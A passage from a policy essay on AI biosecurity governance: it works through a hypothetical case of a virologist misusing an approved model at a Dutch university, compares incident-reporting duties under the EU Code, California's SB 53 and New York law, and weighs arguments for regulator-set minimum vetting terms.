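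Companies that make DNA to order are another checkpoint. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard was due to require them to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only sequences that resemble something on a list. This matters for AI because a model can help design a harmful protein that looks unlike any known toxin. But eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

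Vetting should not be expected to stop everything, since these later checks also exist. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND recommends several layers, including restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Vetting still needs to be careful, because an approved laboratory may already have the virus and the equipment it needs.

### A misuse case at a Dutch university

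Suppose a Dutch university has signed OpenAI's biology addendum for a vaccine project. On 1 March 2027, its named lead discovers that an approved virologist has been using the model to work out how to make a virus spread more easily, a use the application does not cover. The lead tells OpenAI the same day.

The steps required next depend mostly on who has been hurt. In the mildest of three versions, the virologist has done no laboratory work. In the second, a flask has leaked, one colleague is seriously ill and another has died. In the third, the virologist has released a weapon and more than 50 people are dead.

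| Report | Nobody hurt | One death, one serious illness | More than 50 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University to OpenAI, under the contract | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| University to the Dutch authorities, under worker-safety law | None | At once | At once |
| OpenAI to the EU's AI Office, under the Code | No separate report | 10 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI to California | None | Probably none | 15 days |
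| OpenAI to New York | Probably none | Probably none | 72 hours |

The university has a duty to OpenAI under the addendum and to the Dutch authorities under EU rules on biological agents at work, which require employers to report immediately any accident that may have released an agent capable of causing severe illness. The AI Act adds no reporting duty here, because its reporting duties for organisations that use AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as some medical devices, and a model that answers a virologist's questions is not normally one of them. If the virologist also exposed patients' data, the university would usually have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

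OpenAI's European reporting deadlines run from the day it becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. Under the Code, it must report a death within 10 days and serious harm to someone's health within 15, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

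SB 53's definition of an incident has no geographical limit, so OpenAI would have to report the third version to California even though everyone affected was in Europe. If people were still in danger, OpenAI would also have to tell an authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours, and that authority might well be Dutch. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California can pass incident reports to the federal government. SB 53 has no similar arrangement for sending them to the Dutch government or the EU.

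#### The case nobody has to report

In the mildest version, OpenAI could suspend the virologist, conclude that the misuse was deliberate, and not tell any regulator at the time. The Code calls such an event a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss may require OpenAI to revise its Model Report, and OpenAI should send the revision to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. But OpenAI first has to decide that the event undermined its case for safety, and it could instead conclude that catching the virologist showed that its safeguards worked.

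None of these laws requires OpenAI to warn other developers either.

#### When the evidence has already gone

Reporting duties also depend on logs that privacy arrangements may have moved or deleted. If the university uses Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may not learn that its model was connected to a death in the Netherlands until the university shares the conversation, so the 10-day reporting period could start long after the death.

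A final report under the Code has to include the prompts that contributed to the incident, as far as the developer knows them. Suppose the virologist asked the crucial questions in January, and OpenAI deleted its ordinary logs after 30 days because nothing had flagged them, so the prompts were gone by March. The Code requires developers to keep their incident records for at least five years, but they can't keep conversations they deleted before they knew there was an incident.

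### Whether regulators should set minimum terms

SecureBio wants a national standard for access to advanced biological capabilities, so that unverified users do not get them by default. It argues that the early release of Mythos to selected defenders worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. The next company might not, and a laboratory that dislikes one developer's conditions can look for a developer with looser ones.

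Competition makes this worse. The pressure that followed Anthropic's 30-day retention rule produced a better design, but it could as easily have led developers to keep no records. If every developer had to meet the same minimum standard, none would lose customers by meeting it.

Approved laboratories might also benefit from minimum terms. The virology group cannot negotiate with OpenAI over the sole-discretion clause, and a university that refuses to sign does not get the model. A regulator could give every suspended institution the right to be told why it was suspended and to receive a decision within a fixed time. A single university is unlikely to secure these rights on its own.

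The case against fixed rules is that developers are still working out how to run these programmes. If a legislature had written best practice into law in June 2026, it might well have required developers to hold approved users' prompts on their own servers for 30 days, since that was Anthropic's new rule. Such a law would have prohibited Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the prompts with the customer and which Anthropic had not yet finished building.

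Laws also change slowly. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but Anthropic's models change much faster. The DNA screening standard shows that a deadline can arrive before the instructions for meeting it.

Opponents can also cite SecureBio's own view that dangerous capability will emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear line, because a model's help becomes harmful only after someone has obtained materials and made an experiment work. That makes it hard to choose a threshold above which the law should require vetting. If legislators set it too low, they could lock ordinary biologists out of useful models, and small laboratories without lawyers would find it hardest to regain access.

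These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe methods. A regulator could instead require a developer to be able to reconstruct what an approved user asked over the previous six months, without specifying who stores the text. It could also require the developer to answer appeals within 20 working days, without specifying how to review them. Such rules would still apply if the developer changed its model or storage system. But they are vaguer, so the regulator needs staff who can judge whether a new design meets them.

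SecureBio suggests starting with incentives. The federal government could require independent biological testing of any model it buys, and offer some protection from liability to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. This would produce better evidence about models fairly quickly. It would do less to improve vetting unless the testers also submitted false applications for access. The liability protection should not cover a developer that ignored warnings about a laboratory it had approved.

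A good first rule would require developers to tell the regulator about confirmed, deliberate misuse by an approved user, even if nobody was hurt. This would close the gap in the Dutch case without prescribing how developers store logs or design classifiers. It would also create little paperwork. In the earlier example of 20,000 approved users, a developer would file at most a couple of reports a year, compared with about 1,200 if it had to report every flag, nearly all of them about honest scientists.
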